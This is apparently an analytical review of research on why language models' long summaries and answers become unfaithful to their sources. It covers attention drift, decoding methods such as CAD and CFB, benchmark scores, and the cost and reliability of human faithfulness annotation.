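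Runs of errors are easy to mistake for earlier errors causing later ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) put the same factual questions to 16 models separately and in groups of five. Nearly all the models were more accurate when answering the questions separately. Within the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. It also fell from 45% to 24% after three consecutive mistakes, and rose from 30% to 57% after four consecutive correct answers.

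ul Islam and colleagues interpret these streaks as momentum, with errors encouraging further errors. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. A model will tend to get several questions right in a row on a famous subject and several wrong on an obscure one, even if no answer affects the next. The fall from the first question to the fifth may also partly reflect the questions, if the model that wrote them from each article began with the best-known facts.

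A model summarizing a document can go back to the document at every sentence, which the models in these experiments could not do. Errors might therefore propagate less in faithfulness tasks than in biographies written from memory. One direct test would be to plant an unsupported sentence early in a summary and compare what the model writes next with what it writes when the summary is unaltered.

### Attention drift

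A model uses *attention* to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. At the start of a summary, nearly all the earlier text is the source and the instructions, but the model's own writing makes up a growing share as the summary gets longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that attention shifts from the source to the summary, and that the model then becomes less grounded in the source.

Yang and colleagues divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and measured the attention weights between those blocks and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times as high as those for the other two. In Mistral, whose long summaries mostly don't get worse, the weights were similar for all three sentences. They conclude that greater attention to generated text is associated with more hallucination.

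This evidence is correlational. Llama and Mistral differ in their training data and in many other ways, and any of these differences might explain both the attention weights and the unfaithful endings. Causation could also run the other way, since writing a general conclusion may lead a model to attend more to what it has already written. Attention weights also don't reliably show how a model uses a text. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can attend to the right passage and still misinterpret it, and that low weights can mislead because attention is sometimes spread thinly.

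To establish a cause, researchers would need to change the attention and see whether faithfulness changes. *COMPASS* (2025) describes a suitable intervention, which increases attention to the context during generation whenever the model seems likely to hallucinate. Huang, Feng and colleagues instead disabled the parts of the attention mechanism that copy from the context, and answers became much less faithful. This shows that attention to the context is necessary for faithfulness, but not that a loss of attention causes the failures at the end of a summary.

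Other interventions have used very short answers. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia models, which use attention to combine information across a text, with Mamba models, which were trained on the same data but use a different mechanism. The prompt contained a false statement among about 30 lines of text, along with worked examples that asked for answers from the text only. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia gave the text's answer 95.5% of the time and Mamba 76.3%. Sadi and colleagues count this answer as an error because it is false, but it is faithful to the text. Mamba's rate was higher with shorter texts (93.7%), while Pythia's depended much less on length.

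Distance from the relevant information can also affect attention-based models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model had to recall a value from much earlier in the prompt and failed in all 400 attempts. When the researchers restated the information near the question, it succeeded in 399. The source gets further away as a summary grows, so a similar problem could affect its final sentences. But each answer in this experiment was a single token from a fixed set of options, so the result may not apply to writing a paragraph.

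Zhao and colleagues found that the length of the preceding text had little effect on accuracy by itself. They had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on a person's career after another section of varying length. When the earlier section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the accuracy of the career section fell only from 92.50% to 92.26%. This counts against the idea that long outputs are inherently difficult to keep accurate. It is weaker evidence against attention drift in summaries, because the task included no source text from which attention could drift.

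### Running out of material

Zhao and colleagues favour an explanation they call *facts exhaustion*, in which a model starts with the details it has learned best and has to use less certain ones as the answer gets longer. To test it, they kept the total length at 400 words and varied the number of subjects. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one subject, a person's early life or their career, or 200 words on each. For this pair, the share of true claims was 86.0% with one subject and 88.3% with two. Across the three pairs they tried, splitting the text between two subjects improved accuracy by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

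The differences are small but consistent, and they fit the overall four-point drop between the shortest and longest biographies. However, they are differences in factual accuracy, not in faithfulness to a given text. A model writing from memory runs out of facts it knows, whereas a model summarizing a document has the source available and can only run out of material in it.

Models sometimes write an answer even when the source contains nothing relevant. Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize the information in a set of documents about a related subtopic that the documents never discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%. The cat example is a milder case because there is some information, though very little, about one of the two cats.

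Running out of source material is a less convincing explanation for why summaries got worse toward the end in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A 200-word summary cannot use up an 8,000-token article, yet the last part of Llama's short summaries of articles that long scored 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the first part.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues propose a related explanation for models that describe pictures, where the picture serves as the context. They argue that the extra hallucinations in longer descriptions come from the growing need to stay consistent with earlier text, avoid repeating it, and still make the description seem complete, rather than from length itself. They suggest that these demands scatter the model's attention until it cannot identify objects properly. As evidence, they found that attention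 patterns for invented objects resembled one another more than those for real objects did. This finding is also correlational, but it illustrates how drifting attention and a shortage of new things to describe could be parts of the same problem.

### Four attempted remedies

Yang and colleagues tried four existing methods on long summaries of 7,000-token articles, with Llama 3.1 8B as the baseline:

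- *BooookScore* splits the article into chunks of 2,048 tokens, has the model summarize each one separately, and merges the results.
- *MInference* makes long inputs faster to process by computing only part of the attention.
- *LongWriter* is a version of Llama with further training on very long outputs, including DPO.
- *AdaCAD* adjusts the probabilities of the next token to give the context more influence.

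| Method | Average of first four parts | Last part | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

BooookScore came closest to removing the decline, but Yang and colleagues note that it avoids the task of writing a long text directly from a long source. Its success also doesn't show which explanation is right, because working in chunks keeps the relevant source text close, supplies new material for each part, and limits how far an error can spread before the merging stage.

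LongWriter's smaller gap is partly an artefact of the measure, because its score fell to 0.63 in the fourth part and lowered the average that the last part is compared with. Its summaries also averaged 3,291 words, nearly four times the length of the ordinary Llama model's, so each fifth was almost as long as an entire Llama summary.

AdaCAD, a method that increases the context's influence, widened the gap between the last part of a summary and the rest. The average score for the rest rose from 0.74 to 0.80, while the last part stayed at 0.64. If too little influence from the context were the main problem at the end of a summary, AdaCAD should have helped most there.

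## Do larger models or changes at generation time solve the problem?

AdaCAD needs no further training because it changes only how a program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Researchers would have little need for special training data if a method like this made long answers faithful, or if larger models were faithful without it.

### The argument that larger models are less faithful

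Larger models learn more facts in training, so a given document is more likely to contradict something they have learned. Si and colleagues argue that this could make larger models less faithful, and that developers therefore can't rely on scale to fix the problem.

Their main example comes from *FaithEval*, which tests models on documents that don't contain the answer, documents that disagree with one another, and documents that contradict common knowledge. In results Si and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the common-knowledge questions correctly without a document. When it had a document supporting a different answer, it gave the document's answer only 47.5% of the time. Bang and colleagues also report that models often revert to common knowledge in this part of the test.

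The gap is large, but it is between two conditions for one model, so it can't show what happens as models grow. The questions are also multiple choice, and a program grades the answers by matching keywords. Comparing models from the same family, which Si and colleagues also tested, gives better evidence about size. In the table below, the FaithEval and ConFiQA columns give the percentage of short answers that followed an altered context. The other three columns give the percentage of long answers in which the checker MiniCheck found no unsupported statement, for summaries (XSum), simplified texts (WikiLarge) and answers to questions (CLAPNQ).

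| Model | FaithEval | ConFiQA | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.1 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6 | 47.3 | 68.2 | 82.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.0 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.2 | 52.3 | 71.2 | 90.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.9 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 77.4 | 47.2 |

The FaithEval scores support the argument, since Qwen's score falls with every increase in model size. The ConFiQA scores are less consistent, and the larger Llama did much better than the smaller one on the edited passages from Longpre and colleagues (65.0% against 45.2%).

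The largest Qwen model was more faithful than the smallest on all three long tasks. The larger Llama was clearly more faithful than the smaller one on summaries, about equal on simplification and 11 points worse on question answering. Qwen2.5 32B was a strange exception, with only 20.2% of its summaries free of unsupported statements. GPT-4o rated the general quality of those summaries about as highly as the 14B model's, so the 32B model's output format may have caused the checker to make errors. I wouldn't conclude much about size from this result.

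The short tests include a false statement in the context, which makes prior knowledge a handicap. The long tasks mostly use ordinary texts that usually agree with prior knowledge, and the difficulty is reading closely and adding nothing. It makes sense that a more capable model would often do better at the long tasks.

Among older models, the larger ones did not consistently score higher for faithfulness. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families and scored their news summaries with FactKB, an automatic checker. On XSum, the larger model scored 2 to 12 points lower in every family. On CNN/DM, a collection of news articles with longer summaries, two of the larger models scored higher and two lower. Three of the four families were not trained to follow instructions, so these results may not apply to current models.

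*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent results from a Google benchmark. One part of it, FACTS Grounding, tests long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if the judge models find that it contains an unsupported claim or doesn't address the request. In December 2025, the cheaper model from each of three companies scored lower than the more expensive one: GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% and GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, and Grok 4 Fast 43.1% and Grok 4 54.7%. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, but the cheaper ones are presumably smaller. Anthropic's models were an exception, with 54.8% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 56.1% for the cheaper Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error.

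The same leaderboard also measures how well each model answers factual questions from memory. Across the 15 models, recall and grounding scores have a slightly positive correlation, about 0.3, whereas we would expect a negative one if stored knowledge were the main obstacle to faithfulness. OpenAI's o3 fits that explanation, with good recall (57.1%) and poor grounding (36.2%), but Gemini 3 Pro had the best recall (76.4%) and scored 69.0% on grounding. These results show no sign that knowing more makes long answers less faithful. However, fifteen models are too few to establish that knowledge helps, and the documents weren't written to contradict what models know.

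### Do reasoning models write more faithful summaries?

Models that write a chain of thought before answering could use it to check a draft against the source, but they could also use it to draw inferences that the source doesn't support. The cleanest comparisons are between versions of the same model with and without reasoning, and Si and colleagues tested two such pairs. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, shares its base model with DeepSeek V3.

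| Model | FaithEval | ConFiQA | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6 | 36.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 57.0 | 38.7 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 72.2 |

Reasoning raised the FaithEval scores by 9 and 11 points. It made little difference to summaries and simplified texts, where changes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.7. It helped somewhat with long answers to questions. This again suggests that the short conflict tests predict long-form faithfulness poorly.

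Results from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, look worse for reasoning models. In late 2025 it introduced a test in which models summarize more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara prompts the models to use only the passage and make no inferences. A checker from its HHEM family then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

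Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, which Vectara also describes as thinking models, all had rates above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and for complex texts, such as a technical manual.

These are different models, though, not the same model with reasoning switched on and off. A model that writes longer summaries also has more chances to make an unsupported claim, and the hallucination rate doesn't adjust for length. It also excludes refusals, which Vectara reports separately.

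Another leaderboard from Vectara doesn't show the same pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes Vectara's FaithJudge, a judge model that sees examples annotated by people. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), three reasoning models hallucinated less than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The rates were 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.78% for a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, 12.52% for o3-mini and 15.85% for GPT-4o. Larger models didn't always do better, as Qwen2.5 72B had a rate of 20.74% and a Mistral model a third of its size had 17.03%.

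The reasoning models o3 and o4 mini had the two lowest scores on FACTS Grounding, 36.2% and 29.3%, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 45.6%. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, but it scored 69.6%. For long answers, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

### The newest scores

In March 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December 2025 score, and each score in the original table has a margin of error of at least two points.

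As of early December 2026, none of these tests seems to have a public score for the latest models, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. Their general ability is a poor guide to how they would score, because newer models haven't always been more faithful. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% on FACTS Grounding, almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

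Scores from different tests aren't comparable either. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gave GPT-5 a score of 100 out of 100 for avoiding "faithful" hallucinations, a category that also covers formatting errors and failures to follow instructions. On FACTS Grounding, the same model failed about three times in ten.

### Context-aware decoding

*Decoding* is the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Shi and colleagues introduced *context-aware decoding*, or CAD, which runs the model twice at each step, once with the context and once without. It then favours the tokens that the context made more likely. For a question $x$, a context $c$ and the text written so far $y_{<t}$, the new probability of the next token $y_t$ is

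$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

In one of their examples, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA, whose training data was out of date, still answered "Two". The probabilities below are invented to show how CAD could correct this error.

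| Next word | Without the document | With the document | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 62% | 80% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

The document makes "Three" four times as likely, though still not the most likely word. With $\alpha = 1$, CAD multiplies the probability of "Three", 0.4, by 4 to get 1.6. For "Two", it multiplies 0.5 by 0.5/0.8 to get about 0.31. After rescaling, "Three" is the most likely word, about five times as likely as "Two".

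CAD raised LLaMA-30B's exact-match score on the edited passages from Longpre and colleagues from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised the FactKB score of the model's summaries from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. In one XSum example, about the death of an Irish actor, ordinary decoding produced a "Westminister actor" who died "aged 82", details that Shi and colleagues mark as unsupported. The CAD summary covered only his television roles and his death in hospital.

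The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, the one model family already trained to follow instructions. Its 11-billion-parameter version improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on the edited passages and from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN/DM. Its accuracy on the unedited passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model's earlier training on the same questions.

They also applied CAD to seven models from the OPT family, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On the short conflict tasks, larger models gained more, which suggests they had been relying more on memory. On CNN/DM summaries, the gain was about the same at every size. So the scale argument has some support where the context contradicts what the model knows, but not in ordinary summarization.

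In their survey, Huang and colleagues criticize a fixed $\alpha$ for adjusting predictions with the same strength whether or not there is a conflict. AdaCAD varies the strength according to how much the context changes the model's predictions. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another form of contrastive decoding.

### Context-Fidelity Boosting

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler intervention. *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, or CFB, gives a bonus to every token that occurs in the source text. It adds the bonus to the token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

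$$z'(w) = z(w) + b(w)$$

Here $z(w)$ is the original logit of token $w$, $z'(w)$ is the new one, and $b(w)$ is the bonus, which is zero for any token that doesn't occur in the source.

Suppose each word is one token, and a model describing the pneumonia patient's treatment gives "amoxicillin" a probability of 60% and "antibiotics" 40%. Only "antibiotics" occurs in the table. A bonus of 1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7, which raises its probability to 64%.

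CFB has three versions. The static version gives every source token the same bonus. The context-aware version gives a larger bonus when the model's predictions with and without the context differ more. The token-aware version also gives larger bonuses to source tokens that currently receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

The table shows FactKB scores for summaries by three small models, using CAD, AdaCAD and the context-aware version of CFB.

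| Model | Articles | CAD | AdaCAD | CFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | CNN/DM | 96.4 | 85.7 | 95.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | CNN/DM | 97.3 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | CNN/DM | 94.6 | 87.7 | 97.2 |
| Mistral 7B | XSum | 39.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | XSum | 26.9 | 38.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | XSum | 45.8 | 42.8 | 66.9 |

CFB's advantage is large on XSum and small on CNN/DM, where CAD already scored above 94. The main comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods improved on it.

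The ranking reverses on short answers. On the edited passages from Longpre and colleagues, AdaCAD gave the answer substituted into the passage 74% to 87% of the time, compared with 26% to 36% for context-aware CFB. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CFB is better at reinforcing what the source contains, while AdaCAD is better at suppressing memorized knowledge that contradicts it. A developer who chose between them based on short-answer knowledge conflicts would therefore have picked the worse method for summaries.

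Zhang and colleagues also asked three experts to rate outputs for 100 news articles and 100 questions with edited passages. Average faithfulness on a 1-to-5 scale was 3.82 for CAD, 4.03 for AdaCAD and 4.31 for token-aware CFB. GPT-4o, judging separately, counted 1.24, 0.95 and 0.67 hallucinations per output, respectively, so even the best method left about two hallucinations for every three outputs. These averages combine summaries with short answers, so we can't tell from them how faithful the summaries were.

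### Costs and limits

CAD runs the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate CAD's extra computation at a tiny fraction of an ordinary step, but they evidently leave out the second run. The static version of CFB avoids a second run and took 1.38 seconds per CNN/DM summary, compared with 2.00 seconds for the context-aware version and 10.39 seconds for the token-aware version.

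The context-aware version takes little compute partly because, in the published pseudocode, it compares the predictions with and without context only once, before the first word. That comparison covers all of an answer like "Three" but only the first word of a summary, and the resulting bonus stays the same to the end. The method therefore can't adjust if the model relies less on the source as the summary goes on.

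All these methods need the model's probabilities or logits. Many commercial models are available only through interfaces that don't provide these in full, so customers can't use CAD or CFB with them.

Neither method checks whether the context supports a statement, which is a more basic limitation. CAD measures how much the context raises a word's probability, and a context can make an unsupported word more likely. For example, a table that mentions pneumonia and antibiotics makes "amoxicillin" far more probable than it would be without the table, so CAD may promote the word even though the table doesn't support it. CFB would not give "amoxicillin" a bonus, which may be one reason it did better on XSum.

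CFB has trouble when the wrong word is also in the source. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage reports that a survey found the Great Wall of China to be 21,196 kilometres long, not 8,850 as people had believed. Ordinary decoding gave the old figure, while CFB gave the new one and correctly described the old one as an earlier estimate. However, the static version of CFB would give the tokens of both numbers the same bonus, because both occur in the passage.

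Long answers give a model many more chances to combine facts from the source incorrectly. The summary that recommended an ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures" took its facts from the source but attached the wrong weeks to the pictures. A bonus for using source words during generation would encourage this false combination as much as the true one.

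## Why does long-form training data have no standard quality check?

Changes to decoding leave many unsupported statements in long answers, so researchers also try to train models to be faithful. Training needs good examples, or at least a way to tell good answers from bad ones. For short-form question answering, a program can replace the answer in a passage with a different one, and the replacement becomes the correct answer. For a summary, someone has to judge whether the text is good enough to train on, and researchers haven't agreed on how.

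### Two versions of the claim

Si and colleagues write that "there is no standard way to ensure data quality in long-form generation tasks" and cite Duong and colleagues for it. But Duong and colleagues make a different claim, that there is "no standard way to determine if a text is faithful" to its context.

The original statement concerns only faithfulness and applies to texts of any length. Si and colleagues extend it to data quality in general, which also includes coverage, relevance and clear writing, and add a contrast between long and short answers. A text can pass a faithfulness test and still be a poor example. Maynez and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by copying a document's first sentence, which always follows from the document.

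Both statements come from introductions, and neither paper tests them. People can compare a summary with its source, and researchers have devised many procedures for doing so. But the procedures differ in what counts as an error, and people miss errors whichever one they use.

### Reference answers that go beyond the source

The long-form training examples that are easiest to obtain are texts people have already written for some other purpose. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read 500 of the journalists' summaries in the XSum dataset and mark any words that the article didn't support. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three marked at least one word. Information absent from the article appeared in 73.1% of the summaries, and 7.4% misused information the article did contain. For example, a summary might refer to "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the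 office of president without connecting them.

XSum uses the introductory sentence of each BBC article as the "summary" and the rest as the source. Journalists write that sentence to open the story and have no reason to repeat every detail of it later, so the summary can contain details missing from the source even when the journalist made no mistake.

Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions were true and didn't check them. A model can learn to add details without having the journalist's knowledge. The most faithful of the four models Maynez and colleagues tested wrote unfaithful summaries 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than the journalists did, but annotators could confirm only about one in nine of those unfaithful summaries as true. Today's models encode far more facts than these 2020 models did, so more of their additions would probably be true, but those additions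 would still be unfaithful.

Conversation datasets have a similar problem. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examines three collections of human dialogue in which speakers had a text to draw on. Linguists judged whether the text supported each reply in a sample.

| Collection | Wholly unsupported replies | Partly unsupported replies | Total |
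|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% |

When crowdworkers judged a larger sample of 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, the total was 74.4%.

In all three collections, more than half of the hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. In one conversation, a speaker who had been given a definition of surfing was asked whether they surfed, and said they "absolutely love to surf". That is a normal thing for a person to say, but a language model that learned to say it would be making it up. After it was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 put unsupported material in 81.2% of its replies, compared with 62.0% for the humans it was imitating.

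### Contexts that can't support a good answer

Sometimes the reference answer is correct but the context doesn't fully support it. For example, a developer might pair an expert's answer with whatever passages a search engine returns, but the expert may have relied on facts that appear in none of them. Training on this pair teaches the model to answer from outside the context, even if every sentence in the answer is true. A full answer to the question about Russian and British Blue cats would have caused this problem.

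A developer can discard such examples, find better passages or rewrite the answers. In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) started with Wizard of Wikipedia and removed conversations in which the speaker had relied on personal knowledge because there was no text to use. Ten trained crowdworkers then edited 5,649 of the remaining conversations. They had to use only information from the given text, paraphrase it instead of copying, and admit ignorance when the text didn't contain the answer.

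The workers changed 84.7% of the replies. In a sample of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of replies in the original collection. So people can produce mostly faithful data if they have explicit rules and close supervision. These workers had to pass a 20-question test, and a linguistics student reviewed samples of their work every day.

The result is weaker evidence about long answers, because the replies averaged about 20 tokens and the texts they drew on averaged 27. Dziri and colleagues preferred this collection partly because its texts were short and people find longer ones harder to work with.

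Even here, the definition of faithfulness doesn't quite cover what the editors did. The new reply to the question about surfing begins, "Unfortunately, it's impossible for me to surf", and explains that the speaker is a virtual bot. The given text, a definition of surfing, supports neither this statement nor the original one. It makes sense to let a model say what it is, but a checker that compared the reply only with the given text would mark the statement as an error.

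### How often people check, and what it costs

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 summarization papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 73% of them, there was no human evaluation of the long summaries the models wrote. Most of these papers had no human evaluation at all, and 17 had people check only short summaries.

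The other papers had no common method. Twenty-four had people rate whole summaries on a numerical scale, 13 had them choose the better of two, and only four had them label each sentence as right or wrong. Only 12 papers reported how well the annotators agreed. The survey covers the evaluation of model output, not the checking of training data. Most of the studies that used people had them judge fewer than 50 summaries, while a training set can contain thousands.

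Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of checking the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories (the SQuALITY dataset) and biomedical papers (PubMed). In the first, three people each rated the whole summary. In the second, three people judged whether each clause was supported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation of the annotators' scores on a 100-point scale, where lower means closer agreement.

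| Summaries | Rating the whole | Judging each clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Scores are clearly more consistent when annotators judge individual clauses instead of whole summaries, though the much-quoted fall in spread from 18.5 to 6.8 is the largest of the three. The whole-summary ratings for SQuALITY came from an earlier study with different annotators, which may account for some of the difference.

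People can give a summary the same score and still disagree about which clauses are wrong. Suppose two people check the same 20 clauses and each mark two as unsupported, but they pick different ones. Both give the summary 90%, so the spread is zero, yet they disagree about four clauses. This hardly matters for comparing the average quality of two models, but it matters a lot if a developer wants to delete the unsupported clauses before training.

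The same caution applies to checking a random half of the clauses, a shortcut that Krishna and colleagues recommend. The resulting scores ranked summaries in much the same order as a full check did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89). But if a summary has a single unsupported clause, checking half the clauses will miss it half the time.

Krishna and colleagues also timed people as they looked for errors planted in human-written summaries. The median was about 41 seconds per clause overall, and nearly two minutes for the first five clauses, when the source was still unfamiliar. The study's freelancers earned $15 to $20 an hour. If three people each check a 20-clause summary at 41 seconds per clause, the work takes about 41 minutes in total and costs $10 to $14. Checking 10,000 summaries would cost roughly $100,000 to $140,000. Si and colleagues generated 10,000 short questions without human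 annotation.

Checking summaries costs less when the sources are shorter. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) paid each annotator $100 to check 96 summaries of stories that averaged 767 words. With three annotators, that is about $3 per summary, or $31,000 for 10,000 summaries. Duong and colleagues are right that human labels are expensive for a university group, but a large AI company could easily afford them, and making the labels accurate is a harder problem than paying for them.

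### Errors that everyone misses

Subbiah and colleagues collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had three language models summarize each one. Three freelancers judged every sentence. If at least two marked the same sentence as unfaithful, the whole summary counted as unfaithful. By this test, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. The annotators agreed closely enough that most researchers would have accepted the labels. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

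Three of the researchers also judged the summaries before seeing anyone else's labels. All three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed the rest until they reached a verdict. They found errors in 19 summaries that the freelancers had passed, but missed errors in 11 that the freelancers had caught.

In a third, hybrid method, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary and new freelancers decided which were real. This method found the most errors but also raised the most false alarms. In one story, a woman lays a curse on the narrator's father that also ruins the narrator's life. GPT-4 wrongly flagged a summary for calling the narrator a victim of the curse, and the freelancers marked this as a real error.

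Subbiah and colleagues counted 60 of the 96 summaries (62.5%) as unfaithful after reviewing the hybrid method's results and merging all three sets of labels.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found | Summaries passed | Unfaithful summaries among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 35 of 60 | 61 | 25 (41%) |
| Researchers | 43 of 60 | 53 | 17 (32%) |
| GPT-4's suggestions, judged by freelancers | 50 of 60 | 31 | 10 (32%) |

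The last column matters most for training. If a developer kept only the summaries that the freelancers passed, 41% of the training examples would still contain an error. Keeping only those that both the freelancers and the researchers passed would leave 42 summaries, six of them unfaithful.

These figures may be a little too pessimistic. The merged labels include every error that either the freelancers or the researchers reported, so a false alarm from either group would stay in the count. Fiction is also unusually hard to check. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, says "Her heart was mine", and then cuts out her heart to eat it. The freelancers passed a summary that described him as dreaming of finding love. Few business documents are misleading in this way, though they can be misleading in other ways.

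The choice of annotators also made a large difference. In a pilot, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 97% of the summaries faithful, while freelancers from Upwork given the same task labelled 64% faithful.

### One label for a whole answer

Many datasets have only one human label for each summary. Under the usual definition, that label should be "unfaithful" if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply this rule or are more lenient when most of a summary is right.

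They had five language models judge each sentence separately, giving 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. A summary's lowest score represents the strict rule, since one unfaithful sentence brings it to 0, and its average score represents a lenient one. They measured which of the two correlated better with the label for the whole summary. The average did better with all five models in two of the four collections, and with three of the five in the other two.

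This is suggestive, but one of the two clear cases, HaluEval, is doubtful because *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists its annotator as ChatGPT, not people. In the other case, the correlations were weak, and the average led by 0.03 to 0.11.

A manual review gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took summaries that were labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences, and an annotator compared those sentences with the source. Leaving out HaluEval, 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unfaithful. The share of summaries labelled faithful that were flagged this way ranged from 2% in one collection to 40% in another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on lenient labels may learn to tolerate local errors, but they didn't train any models to test this.

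Another weakness of rating answers on a scale is that the ratings can cluster near the top. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from a question-answering system on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 4.78. The system may well have been very faithful, but preference training needs one answer to be better than another, and ratings this close to the maximum show little difference between answers.

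### Disagreement about partial support

Another annotation study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), collected nearly 11,000 human judgements on answers to 36 questions. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. For each judgement, a judge read one sentence of an answer and a passage it cited, then chose full support, partial support or no support. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget allowed for judging only the first. A sentence that drew on two passages could therefore look partly unsupported even if the two together fully supported it.

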